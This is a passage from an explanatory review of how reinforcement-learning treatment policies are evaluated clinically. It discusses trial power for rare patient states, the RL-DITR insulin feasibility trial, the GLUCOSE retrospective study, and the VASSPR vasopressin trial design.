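A controlled trial randomly assigns patients, doctors or whole hospitals to use the policy or not. With enough participants, hidden differences between patients balance out, so the trial can measure whether the policy improves outcomes, though its main result is still an average.

Suppose 20% of patients die under usual care. In a state that affects one patient in 1,000, half die under usual care but all die under the policy. The policy raises overall mortality by only 0.05 percentage points. A trial would need about 10 million patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase in overall mortality.

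A much smaller trial could detect the problem if it looked at that state separately. With 25,000 patients in each group, about 25 per group would be in the state, and we would expect 25 deaths under the policy and 12 or 13 under usual care. Researchers need to name such states before the trial starts, or they will search hundreds of subgroups for bad results and find some by chance. The comparison is also fair only for patients who are in the state when they enter the trial, because the policy may influence which patients reach it later.

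The trial also needs limits that don't depend on the final statistics, such as a ban on withholding vasopressors in deep shock. Zhao argues against putting such rules into the reward as large penalties, because a learned policy can still break a rule when gains elsewhere outweigh the penalty.

### Learned policies tried on patients

Zhao says the field has many policies but little evidence from interventions. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* describes RL-DITR, one of the learned policies to reach patients. It was trained on a model of patients to choose insulin doses. The researchers tested it in simulation and in a blinded comparison with doctors, then ran a feasibility trial in 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes.

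The trial's main endpoint was the change in average daily blood glucose, which fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (p < 0.01), meeting the target set in advance. No patient had severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose) or high glucose with ketosis (a build-up of acids that can become dangerous).

The trial had no control group, so it can't separate the policy's effect from that of hospital meals, closer supervision or other care. None of the 16 patients had a severe event, but the true rate could still be as high as 17%. If a condition affects one in 1,000 patients, the chance that a group of 16 includes anyone with it is only 1.6%. Insulin dosing also gets much quicker feedback than sepsis treatment. The result supports a larger trial, which the researchers recommend.

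*GLUCOSE*, a policy for dosing insulin after heart surgery, was studied in more patients but is supported by a weaker kind of evidence. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* reports training on 5,228 patients and testing on the records of 920 others and of 649 from an external dataset. The policy's estimated reward was 0.0, compared with -1.29 for clinicians, among the 920 patients, and -0.63, compared with -1.02, in the external dataset. Its advantage shrank from 1.29 to 0.39 on the external data. The researchers also compared its doses with those of clinicians and found it similar to or better than senior clinicians on several measures, including safety. This retrospective validation with expert review does not show what would happen to patients who received the policy's doses.

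Sepsis researchers are also running a trial on when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, in septic shock, which is a question that learned policies try to answer. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes the trial, VASSPR, in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. The trial compares two fixed rules, one recommending vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, and the other when it reaches 0.4. (The published abstract has milligrams, evidently a misprint.) The main endpoint is death from any cause within 28 days.

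Hospitals switch between the two rules in a random order, and each adult with septic shock is assigned the rule that the treating hospital is using when treatment starts. Clinicians may depart from the rule, so the trial measures the effect of recommending it. A hospital would probably also use a learned policy as a recommendation.

VASSPR doesn't test a learned policy, but a trial with the same design could compare one with a fixed threshold. The two rules in VASSPR give different advice only when the dose is at least 0.1 and below 0.4, so many patients with milder shock will receive the same care under both. A trial of a learned policy that mostly agrees with clinicians would have the same difficulty, so it would need enough patients for whom the advice differs.
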